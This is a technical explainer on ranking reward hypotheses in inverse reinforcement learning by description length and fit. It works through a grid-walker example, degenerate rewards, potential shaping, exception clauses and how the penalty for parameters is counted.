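# Description length against fit when ranking reward hypotheses inferred from behavior

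## What does it mean to rank reward hypotheses by length and fit?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function (a rule that gives better outcomes or actions higher scores), and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observer starts with the behavior and tries to find the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem this form and identified its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal.

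An observer cannot record rewards, so watching more carefully does not remove the difficulty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. In each case, the log contains situations and choices but not the reward. The observer therefore needs a rule for choosing among reward hypotheses (candidate reward functions) that all fit the log.

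The minimum description length (MDL) principle is one rule for ranking reward hypotheses. It adds two quantities for each hypothesis, both measured in bits, and ranks the hypothesis with the smallest sum first. The description length is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis in a chosen language. The fit is the number of bits needed to write down the observed actions given the hypothesis, so fewer bits mean a better fit.

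### A walker on a grid

Suppose a person walks on a 10-by-10 grid, where each cell is a state. The four actions are steps north, south, east and west, and a step into the edge leaves the walker in place. The walk ends at one goal cell. The reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. A reward counts for slightly less the later it comes, so shorter routes are worth more. The observer knows all this except which cell is the goal, so there are 100 reward hypotheses, one per cell.

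A policy is a rule that gives the walker's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for what turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A perfectly rational planner on the grid always picks a step that shortens the route. When a step east and a step north would do equally well, we assume the walker closes the east–west distance first, so that each cell has exactly one best move for any goal.

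But people make mistakes, and if the observer assumed a planner that never does, a single wrong step would give the true goal a probability of zero. The observer therefore needs a noise model, a fixed planner that mostly picks good actions and errs at random. The walker takes the best move with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random, including the best one. The best move therefore has probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, and each of the other three has probability 0.025.

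Working methods use similar models. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) also starts from the optimal policy for each candidate reward and perturbs it so that every action gets some probability. The softmax rule, used in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is more common. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterward, and c expresses confidence in the agent's skill. Under softmax, mistakes that lose more expected reward are less likely. The grid example treats every wrong step as equally likely, which is cruder but makes the arithmetic easy.

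Either way, the noise model treats mistakes as independent accidents, which is a strong assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are often systematic, and that repeated errors of the same kind lead to wrong conclusions when the inference is based on random ones. Under this noise model, a walker who forgets the same shortcut every day will appear to dislike it.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behavior?

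An observer who wants to predict or reproduce the walk could skip the reward and learn the policy directly from pairs of states and actions. Researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioral cloning. It doesn't require assuming that the walker is good at anything.

The usual argument for the reward is that it is shorter and transfers better. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, described the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The grid example supports this. A table with one best move for each of 100 cells takes 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits, while naming the goal takes fewer than 7. The planner needs bits too, but the observer writes it once and it serves every goal. If a wall is then built across the grid, the old table still steers the walker into the wall, whereas the goal and the planner together produce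 a new route.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice, shows the same advantage at larger scale. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences from their purchases and trades, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. The survey also reports that researchers working on Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. That reward function had 360 million parameters, so shortness is a common advantage of rewards but not a guaranteed one.

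Transfer also depends on having found the right reward. Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can imply identical behavior in one environment and different behavior once the consequences of actions change. An observer who picks the wrong one will see no sign of the mistake until those consequences change, for example when a wall is added.

### From Bayes' rule to two lengths

Bayesian IRL ranks the candidates by probability. It needs a model that links rewards to actions, here the noise model, and a prior, meaning a weight for each reward function before any action comes in. Write R for a reward function and D for the observed actions. Bayes' rule, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it, is then:

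P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if R is the true reward. On the grid, the observer calculates it by multiplying together a factor of 0.925 for each best move and 0.025 for each other move. The left-hand side is the posterior, the weight of R after the observations. P(D) is the same for every R, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

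The columns run from 1 in the west to 10 in the east, and the walker starts in column 4. The observer sees four moves: east, east, west, east. If the goal is in column 9 of the same row, three of the moves are best and one is a slip, so the likelihood is 0.925³ × 0.025, or about 0.0198. If the goal is in column 1 of that row, one move is best and three are slips, so the likelihood is 0.925 × 0.025³, or about 0.0000145. Given equal priors, the eastern goal is 1,369 times as probable as the western one, despite the step west. However, all 40 cells in columns 7 to 10 have the same likelihood as the eastern goal, because east is the best move toward each of them from every cell the walker stood in. The nine cells of column 6 outside the walker's row also have this likelihood, because east is best in columns 4 and 5 and north or south is best in column 6, which leaves the step west as the only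 slip. The tenth cell of column 6 is excluded because the walk would have ended there. In total, 49 cells tie for the highest likelihood.

Taking negative base-2 logarithms turns the products into sums:

−log₂ P(R | D) = −log₂ P(R) − log₂ P(D | R) + log₂ P(D)

The most probable reward is the one for which the left-hand side is smallest. Since the last term never varies, the observer can find it by minimizing the other two. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive MDL from Bayes' rule by this step, and what remains is to see why −log₂ of a probability deserves to be called a length. Two small codes for four items show it:

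- Four items with probability 1/4 each: codewords 00, 01, 10, 11, so 2 bits each, and −log₂(1/4) = 2.
- Four items with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8: codewords 0, 10, 110, 111, so 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, again −log₂ of each probability.

In both codes, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. This requirement limits how many codewords can be short. A codeword of L bits uses up a share 2^−L of the available strings, and the shares, like probabilities, cannot add up to more than 1. Giving one item a short codeword therefore means giving others longer ones. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, by Grünwald, states that every probability distribution has a matching code of this kind and every code of this kind has a matching distribution. Lengths that are not whole numbers are not a problem, because rounding adds at most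 one bit in total for a long sequence of actions.

The two terms are the lengths of the two parts of a message, so the literature calls this a two-part code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sender, Alice, who first transmits a hypothesis to a receiver, Bob, and then transmits the data encoded with its help. In the grid example, both know the starting cell and the noise model. Alice names the goal, which takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits when all cells have equal prior weight. She then sends the moves, using 0.11 bits for each best move and 5.32 bits for each other move. The moves above take 5.66 bits if she named the goal in column 9 and 16.08 bits if she named the goal in column 1. The difference of 10.42 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor of 1,369.

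Every goal cell takes the same 6.64 bits to specify, so fit alone determines the ranking of these 100 hypotheses. Length starts to matter once the observer allows more elaborate hypotheses, such as a goal plus an exception clause that specifies one more action in one cell. Each such clause lengthens the hypothesis and may shorten the encoding of the moves. Without a penalty for length, the elaborate hypotheses would always do at least as well, including the degenerate one that rewards exactly the moves the walker made. Grünwald illustrates the same problem with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points at different horizontal positions, but it typically predicts the next point very badly.

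The hypothesis with the shortest total length may not give the best prediction. Vitányi and Li consider a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence so far gives the lower value a 2/3 chance of being right. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction is 4/9, the average of the two values weighted by their chances of being right. With 49 goal cells tied for first place, an observer predicting the walker's next twenty steps should also average over the hypotheses.

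### Which language should the observer count in?

The noise model determines how many bits the moves take, but the number of bits for the hypothesis depends on the code chosen. Grünwald calls this a problem for the simple two-part version of MDL, because the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. Shaw and colleagues make the same point in Bayesian terms, saying that choosing a code for hypotheses amounts to choosing a prior. Vitányi and Li openly accept that, because the true prior is usually unknown, MDL in effect replaces it with one fixed by the code. Under that prior, a hypothesis of L bits has weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight.

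The most general choice of code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Grünwald illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can output a sequence that repeats 0001. If the sequence came from tossing a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. The chance that the program is more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence is below one in a million. This holds only if the language is fixed in advance. Anyone who has already seen the sequence can invent a language in which the single symbol 1 stands for it, and could make any reward hypothesis look simple in the same way.

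Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language used. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for an object differ by at most a constant, which is the same for all objects and is roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. This constant hardly matters for very long data but can matter a great deal for short data, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that it can be arbitrarily large. A constant of 100 bits, which would be modest for a translator, could outweigh the 10.42-bit difference between the eastern and western goals.

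Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. Shaw and colleagues use approximations that consider only programs within a limit on time and memory. Grünwald's practical MDL replaces general-purpose languages with a narrower code, in which the shortest description is always computable. "Name one of the 100 cells" is a code of this kind. But some regular behavior has no short description in such a code. For example, a walker who always heads for whichever cell is in the sun has a simple goal, but no hypothesis on the observer's list expresses it.

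## How can a reward function make any behavior look optimal?

A degenerate reward makes a behavior optimal, whatever that behavior is. Researchers know several, each with a short proof. None requires an unusual planner. The zero, policy-matching and history-matching rewards below work for a perfectly rational agent, which picks a policy with the highest expected total reward. The log-policy reward works for a common type of agent that also values variety. Letting the planner vary would create more degenerate cases, but here it stays fixed.

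### Zero, policy-matching and history-matching rewards

A reward function that gives 0 for every action in every state makes any behavior optimal, because every policy then has a total reward of 0 and none does better than the observed one. Any other constant reward has the same effect. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) lists the constant reward as a pathological solution to IRL.

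The policy-matching reward gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. The policy collects 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so no other policy can do better. Unlike with the zero reward, every departure from the policy reduces the total reward. This assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. If the agent sometimes goes east and sometimes north from one cell, the reward has to give 1 for both, and an agent that always went east would do just as well.

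The walker's four moves were east from column 4, east from column 5, west from column 6 and east from column 5 again. The walker never took two different actions in the same cell, so a policy-matching reward fits the whole record by rewarding east in columns 4 and 5 and west in column 6. If this hypothesis is correct, the step west was not a slip, and the walker will move back and forth between columns 5 and 6 forever.

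The history-matching reward is a utility function that scores a whole history of states and actions at once, giving 1 to the exact recorded history and 0 to every other. If nothing in the world is random, the agent that produced the record scores 1, the maximum. If the world is partly random, the recorded action is still optimal as long as events follow the record, because any other action makes a score of 1 impossible. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses this construction, citing Rohin Shah, to argue that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, which here means acting as if maximizing some utility function.

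If the walker's fifth move were east from column 6, that cell would have two recorded actions, and the policy-matching reward above would no longer fit. A history-matching utility would still fit, because it would include the fifth move.

### The logarithm of the policy

Many IRL methods assume an agent that maximizes its reward plus an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions. For action probabilities p it equals −Σ p log p, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The agent's best policy is the softmax rule, with Q now including future bonuses, so every action has nonzero probability. A larger bonus weight makes the choices more even. Below, the bonus has weight 1 and logarithms are natural.

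The zero reward is not degenerate for this agent. With only entropy to collect, and the same number of actions available everywhere, the agent has a single best policy, which is to choose completely at random. But another degenerate reward exists:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the observed policy gives to action a in state s. To see that π is optimal, suppose the agent follows some policy p instead. Its expected reward plus bonus in state s is then

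Σ p(a|s) log π(a|s) − Σ p(a|s) log p(a|s)

This is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and π, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is never negative and equals 0 only if the distributions are the same. So the agent gets at most 0 in any state, and gets 0 in every state only by following π.

Apart from the base of the logarithm, this reward is minus the number of bits needed to encode the action under π, so it is the policy in another notation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that running a standard form of IRL over the log-policy rewards of a class of policies is therefore equivalent to behavioral cloning, which fits the policies directly to the data by maximum likelihood.

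### The part of the reward that behavior leaves free

The log-policy reward belongs to a larger family. Cao and colleagues prove that π is optimal for the agent with an entropy bonus under exactly these rewards:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the present value of one unit of reward received a step later. E[ν(s′)] is the average of ν over the states that may follow action a in state s. The observer can assign any number to each state through ν, and ν will still be the agent's value function, the expected total of rewards and bonuses from each state onward.

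If each of 100 cells offers four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. It doesn't determine the other 100, which are the values of ν. The entropy bonus gives each reward function a single optimal policy, but as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, different reward functions can share the same optimal policy.

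Researchers call the added term, ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)], potential shaping. When an agent moves from s to s′, the term adds ν(s) to its reward and subtracts γν(s′). The next step adds ν(s′), which is worth γν(s′) after discounting and so cancels the subtraction. Over the whole future, only the value of ν in the starting state remains, and no action can change that. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains the same fact through the softmax rule. Shaping shifts the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their probabilities stay the same.

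For example, suppose a person is either at home or at a café, and at each step can stay or go to the other place. The person leaves home with probability 0.75 and the café with probability 0.5. Let γ be 0.5, and let ν be 0 for home and 4 for the café.

| Place | Action | π | log π | Shaped reward | Q (shaped reward + half of next ν) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 0.25 | −1.386 | −1.386 + 0 − 0 = −1.386 | −1.386 + 0 = −1.386 |
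| Home | leave | 0.75 | −0.288 | −0.288 + 0 − 2 = −2.288 | −2.288 + 2 = −0.288 |
| Café | stay | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 + 4 − 2 = 1.307 | 1.307 + 2 = 3.307 |
| Café | leave | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 + 4 − 0 = 3.307 | 3.307 + 0 = 3.307 |

At home, e^−1.386 is 0.25 and e^−0.288 is 0.75, so the softmax rule returns the observed probabilities. At the café, the two values of Q are equal, so each action has probability 0.5. The value of a place is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over its actions. This is log 1 = 0 for home and 0.693 + 3.307 = 4 for the café, so ν is the value function, as the theorem requires.

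The two rewards suggest very different people. Under the log-policy reward, leaving home is more pleasant in itself than staying, while under the shaped reward it is less pleasant, but the café makes up for it. We cannot tell which reward is correct by observing when this person comes and goes.

Suppose the front door jams, so anyone who tries to leave stays at home. The log-policy reward implies that the person keeps trying 75% of the time, because the proof that π is optimal doesn't depend on where actions lead. Under the shaped reward, the attempts fall to about 29%, since leaving no longer leads to the café and is unpleasant in itself. (This assumes that the numbers in the shaped column stay fixed. If the shaping term were recalculated for the jammed door, it would again have no effect on behavior.) The log-policy reward fails in the same way as the copied table that steers the walker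 into a new wall.

Economists reached the underlying result earlier. In their models of dynamic discrete choice, each action has a temporary private appeal, or shock, that the economist can't see, and people pick whatever is best at the moment. Kang proves that for one standard distribution of these shocks, suitably scaled, the choice probabilities are identical to those of an agent with an entropy bonus, even though the people in the model don't value variety. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that choices alone do not determine people's utilities. The economist must first fix the discount rate, the distribution of the shocks and the preferences for one reference action, and then exactly one set of utilities fits the choice probabilities. The unknown preferences for the reference action play the same role as ν.

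Magnac and Thesmar also repeat Charles Manski's observation that the choices of any forward-looking person can also be explained as those of someone who ignores the future. The log-policy reward gives one such explanation. It makes the value of every state 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another.

The formula with ν does not cover every planner. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to other smooth bonuses, but not to agents that always take the best action, or that usually take it and otherwise choose at random. Such behavior shows which action is best but not by how much. The walker's noise model works this way, so even complete knowledge of the walker's policy would constrain the reward less than the formula does.

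### What do these rewards predict in a state never visited?

Take the cell in column 2 of the walker's row, which the walker never entered. If the goal is in column 9 of that row, the walker should go east from there with probability 0.925. The degenerate rewards do much worse:

- **Zero reward:** all four moves are equally good, so it predicts nothing.
- **History-matching:** a visit to column 2 is already a departure from the record. The utility will be 0 whatever the walker does next, so again all four moves are equally good.
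- **Policy-matching:** an observer who knows the whole policy can write in the right action for column 2, but the prediction then comes from the policy. An observer who has only the record must make something up. With a reward of 0 for every action in unvisited cells, the walker should head east to where the paid moves are. With a reward of 1 for every action there, all moves are equally good. Both versions fit the record.
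- **Log-policy:** Cao and colleagues estimate π(a|s) as the share of visits to s in which the agent took action a. For a cell with no visits, this share is 0/0, and the reward is undefined.

The zero and history-matching rewards have opposite faults, although neither predicts anything about column 2. Under the zero reward every move is equally good, so it doesn't predict the recorded moves either. The noise model then gives each move a probability of 1/4, and encoding the four moves takes 8 bits, compared with 5.66 bits for the goal in column 9. Fit alone therefore ranks the zero reward below that goal.

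This kind of fit is missing for agents that never err, so *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay on measuring how purposeful an agent is, adds a substitute. The substitute is a penalty on each utility function, equal to the number of extra bits needed to single out the agent's behavior among all the behaviors that the function makes optimal. A utility function that is always 0 makes every behavior optimal, so its penalty is nearly the length of a full description of the agent's behavior.

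History-matching predicts every recorded move but makes no predictions about later ones. It fits the record as well as the noise model allows, so the observer can never rank it lower for poor fit. The observer has to consider its length or wait for the walker's next move.

### Does "any behavior" include going in circles?

A commenter on *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* objected that some behavior maximizes no utility function, and gave the example of an agent that always goes from state A to state B, from B to C and from C back to A. If each move shows that the agent prefers the next state to the current one, then B must have a higher utility than A, C than B, and A than C, which is impossible.

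The essay's author replied that the utility function can depend on the whole history. It can then score a history by whether the agent went to B after every A, to C after every B and to A after every C. A policy-matching reward achieves the same without histories, because it assigns reward to moves instead of places.

So the objection works only against utilities over single states, and it fails even there if A, B and C all have the same utility, because going in circles is then as good as anything else. If the utilities differ and the agent can stay where it is, it would do better to stop in the best state, so going in circles can't be optimal.

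The commenter then made what seems to me a better point about prediction.

After the history A, B, C, A, an observer can choose any utility function that rises with each recorded step. The record doesn't show whether the agent would rather go on to B or stay in A, so the function may assign higher utility to either. The author answered that the construction starts from the agent's complete rule of behavior, not from a list of observations. That is correct, but an observer doing IRL has only the list, and many rules fit that list, each with its own utility function.

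### Rewards that depend only on the state of the world

One response is to allow only rewards that depend on the current state. This generally rules out the policy-matching and log-policy rewards, because they depend on actions. It also rules out history-matching rewards, provided the state contains no trace of the past. If the walker leaves footprints in snow and the state includes them, a reward can still favor the right history by favoring the footprints it leaves.

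With a state-based reward, an agent with an entropy bonus can behave in ways that are not optimal for any reward. The person with the café is an example. Staying and leaving give the same immediate reward, so the choice depends only on the value of the place each action leads to. Leaving home three times out of four is optimal only if the café has a higher value than home, but leaving the café half the time is optimal only if the two values are equal, so no state-based reward makes both optimal.

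The restriction rules out less when the agent is perfectly rational. It still allows the zero reward, which is a constant function of the state and makes every behavior optimal. It also allows some contrived rewards, such as a reward of 1 for each arrival in column 5 or column 6 of the walker's row. That reward makes all four recorded moves optimal and again implies that the walker will shuttle between the two cells. The restriction also excludes some sensible preferences. For example, someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what happened earlier as well as the current state.

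Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) proposes a more careful version of the restriction. A label such as "column 6" has no meaning by itself, so Kosoy defines a state by the probability of every sequence of observations under every policy the agent might follow from then on. Two situations that no experiment could tell apart therefore count as the same state. An instrumental reward function is a continuous function of these states that values a coin toss between two states at the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

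An instrumental reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached a state. If the circling agent returns to A and nothing else has changed, A must have the same reward as the first time. Kosoy contrasts this with "semi-instrumental" rewards, which may also depend on the history of observations. For any policy, one can easily construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal, whatever the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, so without further assumptions these rewards can't distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behavior. For instrumental rewards, Kosoy writes only that optimality "seems like a stronger condition". The café example also suggests this, but only for the agent with an entropy bonus.

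Kosoy has also suggested applying Occam's razor directly, by requiring short descriptions of both the utility function and the agent's prior beliefs. The rationale is that treating a system as if it had goals is useful only if doing so shortens the description of what it does. *Consequentialists*, an essay on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, also attributes the problem to the lack of a simplicity requirement. The theorem shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts to maximize expected utility, but since the utility function can be as complex as needed, any physical system can satisfy the theorem trivially.

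Kosoy's two remedies, requiring the reward to depend only on the state and to have a short description, exclude different reward functions. The first excludes a reward of 1 for every step clockwise, which is short but depends on the action. A reward with an unrelated number for each of the 100 cells meets that requirement, but its description is too long for the second. The zero reward meets both, since it is constant across states and about as short as a reward function can be, so only its poor fit counts against it.

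## When does specifying one more action pay for itself?

Suppose the observer has a longer record of 200 moves, made over several walks to the same goal. The walker takes the best move 185 times and some other move 15 times. The noise model predicts slips at exactly this rate, because the three wrong moves have a combined probability of 0.075, and 0.075 × 200 is 15. Alice and Bob know in advance where each walk starts and how many moves it contains. (The bit counts for the grid are calculations made for this example, not published results.)

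### The totals

If Alice names the right goal, the 185 best moves take 20.81 bits and the 15 slips take 79.83 bits, for a total of 100.64 bits. The table compares this hypothesis with three degenerate rewards.

| Reward hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach this cell | 6.64 | 100.64 | 107.28 |
| Policy-matching, with one action listed for each cell | 200 | 100.64 | 300.64 |
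| Zero reward | about 0 | 400 | 400 |
| History-matching | 400 | 22.49 | 422.49 |

The policy-matching reward in the table lists the best move toward the goal in every cell. The observer could instead list whatever the walker did in each cell, which would fit some of the slips. But even if the walker never took two different moves in the same cell, the total would be 222.49 bits, more than twice the goal's total.

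The history-matching reward contains the whole record, at 2 bits per move. The noise model still gives each recorded move a probability of only 0.925, which adds 22.49 bits. Switching the noise off would save those bits and bring the total to 400, the same as the zero reward. History-matching can never beat pure chance in this code, because copying the moves into the reward takes as many bits as sending them with no hypothesis.

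A general-purpose programming language gives history-matching more ways to compress the record, because Alice can then describe it as "the walk to this cell, with these 15 slips" and encode only that history. If the moves have no pattern, no such short description exists, and history-matching beats chance by at most a constant. If they do have a pattern, history-matching still does worse than the hypothesis whose pattern it uses, since it needs extra bits to turn the description into a reward and another 0.11 bits per move for the noise.

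If the walker had moved at random, the probability that some goal cell would save 292 bits or more over chance would be at most 2^−292. This follows from the no-hypercompression inequality, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents. Suppose the data come from a distribution P₀, and the observer has fixed another code in advance, with corresponding probabilities P₁. The probability that this code is shorter than the code based on P₀ by K bits or more is at most 2^−K. The reason is that the average of P₁(data)/P₀(data) under P₀ is at most 1, because the probabilities under P₁ add up to at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches 2^K or more with probability at most 2^−K.

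### The rule for an exception clause

Suppose that in one cell on the route the walker steps north instead of east, perhaps to pass a bakery. The observer can treat the step as a slip or add an exception clause to the reward. If the action has probability p without the clause and q with it, then each occurrence takes −log₂ p bits before and −log₂ q bits after. The clause pays for itself if

n · log₂(q/p) > L

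where n is the number of times the clause applies and L is the number of bits needed to name the place and the action.

Naming one of 100 cells takes 6.64 bits, and naming one of the three moves other than the expected one takes 1.58 bits, so L is 8.23 bits. The clause raises the probability of the northward step from 0.025 to 0.925, a factor of 37, which saves 5.21 bits each time the step occurs. The observer should treat a single northward step as noise because it saves less than L, but two in the same cell save 10.42 bits, which is enough to justify writing them into the reward.

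This calculation assumes that the walker stepped north on every visit. If the walker sometimes went east from the same cell, the clause turns those moves into slips, and each takes 5.21 more bits to encode. So n has to be the number of northward steps minus the number of eastward ones, and the clause is worth adding if n is at least two. In ten visits, this means at least six steps north if the rest are east.

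The calculation also assumes that the clause changes the best move in only one cell. A bonus just large enough to reverse the choice there can satisfy this assumption. With a much larger bonus, the walker should go out of its way to collect it, so the hypothesis would predict different moves in the surrounding cells too.

Researchers worked out the same trade-off for classification rules long before anyone applied it to rewards. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle. *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) applied it to decision trees, which sort objects into classes through a series of tests. The sender transmits a tree and then lists the objects it misclassifies. A branch stays only if it saves more bits in exceptions than it takes to describe, so the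 tree leaves out patterns found in only a few cases.

Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992), in *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, tested the idea on programs that learn logical rules from examples. They counted a rule as significant if it shortened the total description of the examples. In three domains, this test found more of the significant rules than other tests did. It also reliably identified deliberately added noise as data that no rule could compress.

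The test can still accept a false clause by chance. Suppose the walker visits each of the 100 cells exactly twice and every deviation is a slip. The probability of making the same wrong move on both visits to a given cell is 3 × 0.025², or about 0.0019. Over 100 cells, there is a 17% chance that at least one false clause shortens the total description. The no-hypercompression inequality gives an upper bound of 22%, because a clause that covers two identical slips saves only 2.19 bits after counting its own length. A cautious observer could require a larger saving. With three identical slips, the saving is 7.40 bits, and the bound falls below 1%.

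### An action that occurs only once

A clause can also name a moment instead of a cell, for example "on move 57, step north". Such a clause can apply only once. Let N be the number of moves, |A| the number of available actions and ε the share of moves that the walker picks at random, which has been 0.1 so far. Naming the moment takes log₂ N bits and naming the unexpected action takes log₂(|A| − 1). Under the noise model, that action had probability ε/|A|. The most a clause can do is make it certain, which saves log₂(|A|/ε) bits. The clause therefore pays only if

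log₂(|A|/ε) > log₂ N + log₂(|A| − 1)

which simplifies to

εN < |A|/(|A| − 1)

A random pick is wrong with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|, so the expected number of slips in the record is εN(|A| − 1)/|A|. Specifying a one-time action in the reward shortens the total description only if this number is below 1. The walker's noise model predicts 15 slips, so the clause takes more bits than it saves, 9.23 against 5.32.

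Now suppose the observer believes that the walker is almost perfectly rational and sets ε to 0.001. The expected number of slips is then 0.15. Each slip takes log₂ 4,000 = 11.97 bits to encode, so replacing it with a 9.23-bit clause saves 2.74 bits. Adding a clause for each of the 15 slips shortens the total from 186.3 to 145.3 bits, so the observer concludes that the walker wanted to leave the route at those 15 moments.

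The better explanation, with ε at 0.1 and no clauses, takes 107.28 bits, but an observer who has fixed ε at 0.001 will never consider it. A noise model that makes errors too improbable is an inefficient code for slips. Quinlan and Rivest describe the same error in decision trees, which come out too large when the code for exceptions is inefficient and too small when the code for trees is.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for agents that follow the softmax rule. It proves that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed confidence parameter c rises. Overconfidence is therefore penalized more heavily under softmax than on the grid, because the penalty in bits for a mistake grows in proportion to c under softmax but only with the logarithm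 of 1/ε on the grid.

The simulations used grids of colored cells and 1,000 candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of colors. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback, such as a demonstrated route or a choice between two routes. The researchers measured regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. When the person was very error-prone, assuming c = 1 led to much more regret than first estimating c from feedback about four known rewards. Using the estimated c worked about as well as using the true c.

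Ghosal and colleagues advise assuming too little rationality rather than too much. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward still has the highest likelihood under any value of c, though other rewards may tie with it. But the observer then needs more evidence to recognize a real preference. In the grid, with ε at 0.5, an exception clause saves only 2.32 bits per visit, so recognizing a real preference for passing the bakery takes four identical detours instead of two.

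*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed their labelers followed the softmax rule 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random, which is very close to the walker's noise model. The survey also notes that researchers can't estimate c without a known reward, because doubling every reward and halving c leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The grid's noise model avoids this problem because its error rate doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

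The error rate can also vary between observations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the rationality parameter to reflect how reliable each human judgment is likely to be, so that the inferred reward is less likely to fit the effects of bias. For instance, if the walker is known to be careless after dark, a higher ε for evening walks would mean that slips on those walks take fewer bits to encode, so clauses based on them would be harder to justify.

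### How many bits does an adjustable number need?

If Alice doesn't know ε, she can choose the value that fits best, but she must then send it to Bob. A real number has infinitely many digits, so she has to round it. *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length* (Rissanen, 1983) treats the precision as one more thing to optimize, because extra digits lengthen the hypothesis and rounding worsens the fit.

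The best precision for a parameter depends on the amount of data. Near the best-fitting value, the loss of fit is roughly proportional to the number of observations n times the square of the rounding error. An error of about 1/√n therefore lengthens the encoding by a fraction of a bit or so, however long the record is, and finer precision is wasted. The number of values worth distinguishing grows like √n, so specifying one takes ½ log₂ n bits, or 3.82 bits for 200 moves. In the walker's record, giving the slip rate as 8% instead of 7.5% lengthens the encoding of the moves by only 0.05 bits.

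The same charge applies to real-valued reward weights. Suppose the walker may also dislike mud and like shade, and the reward has a weight for each. For a hypothesis with k weights, the total is then approximately

−log₂ P(D | R) + (k/2) log₂ n

where R has the best-fitting weights. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in bits. On a record of 200 observations, the weight for mud has to improve the fit by more than 3.82 bits to earn its place.

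Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived the criterion from Bayes' rule without mentioning codes. He gave each model a prior probability and averaged the likelihood over its parameters. As n grows, the logarithm of the result is the best log-likelihood minus (k/2) log n, plus a remainder that stays bounded. The prior affects only the remainder, so with enough data the penalty is the same for any of these priors. With 200 observations, however, a remainder of a few bits can be as large as the penalty, so the formula is only a rough guide.

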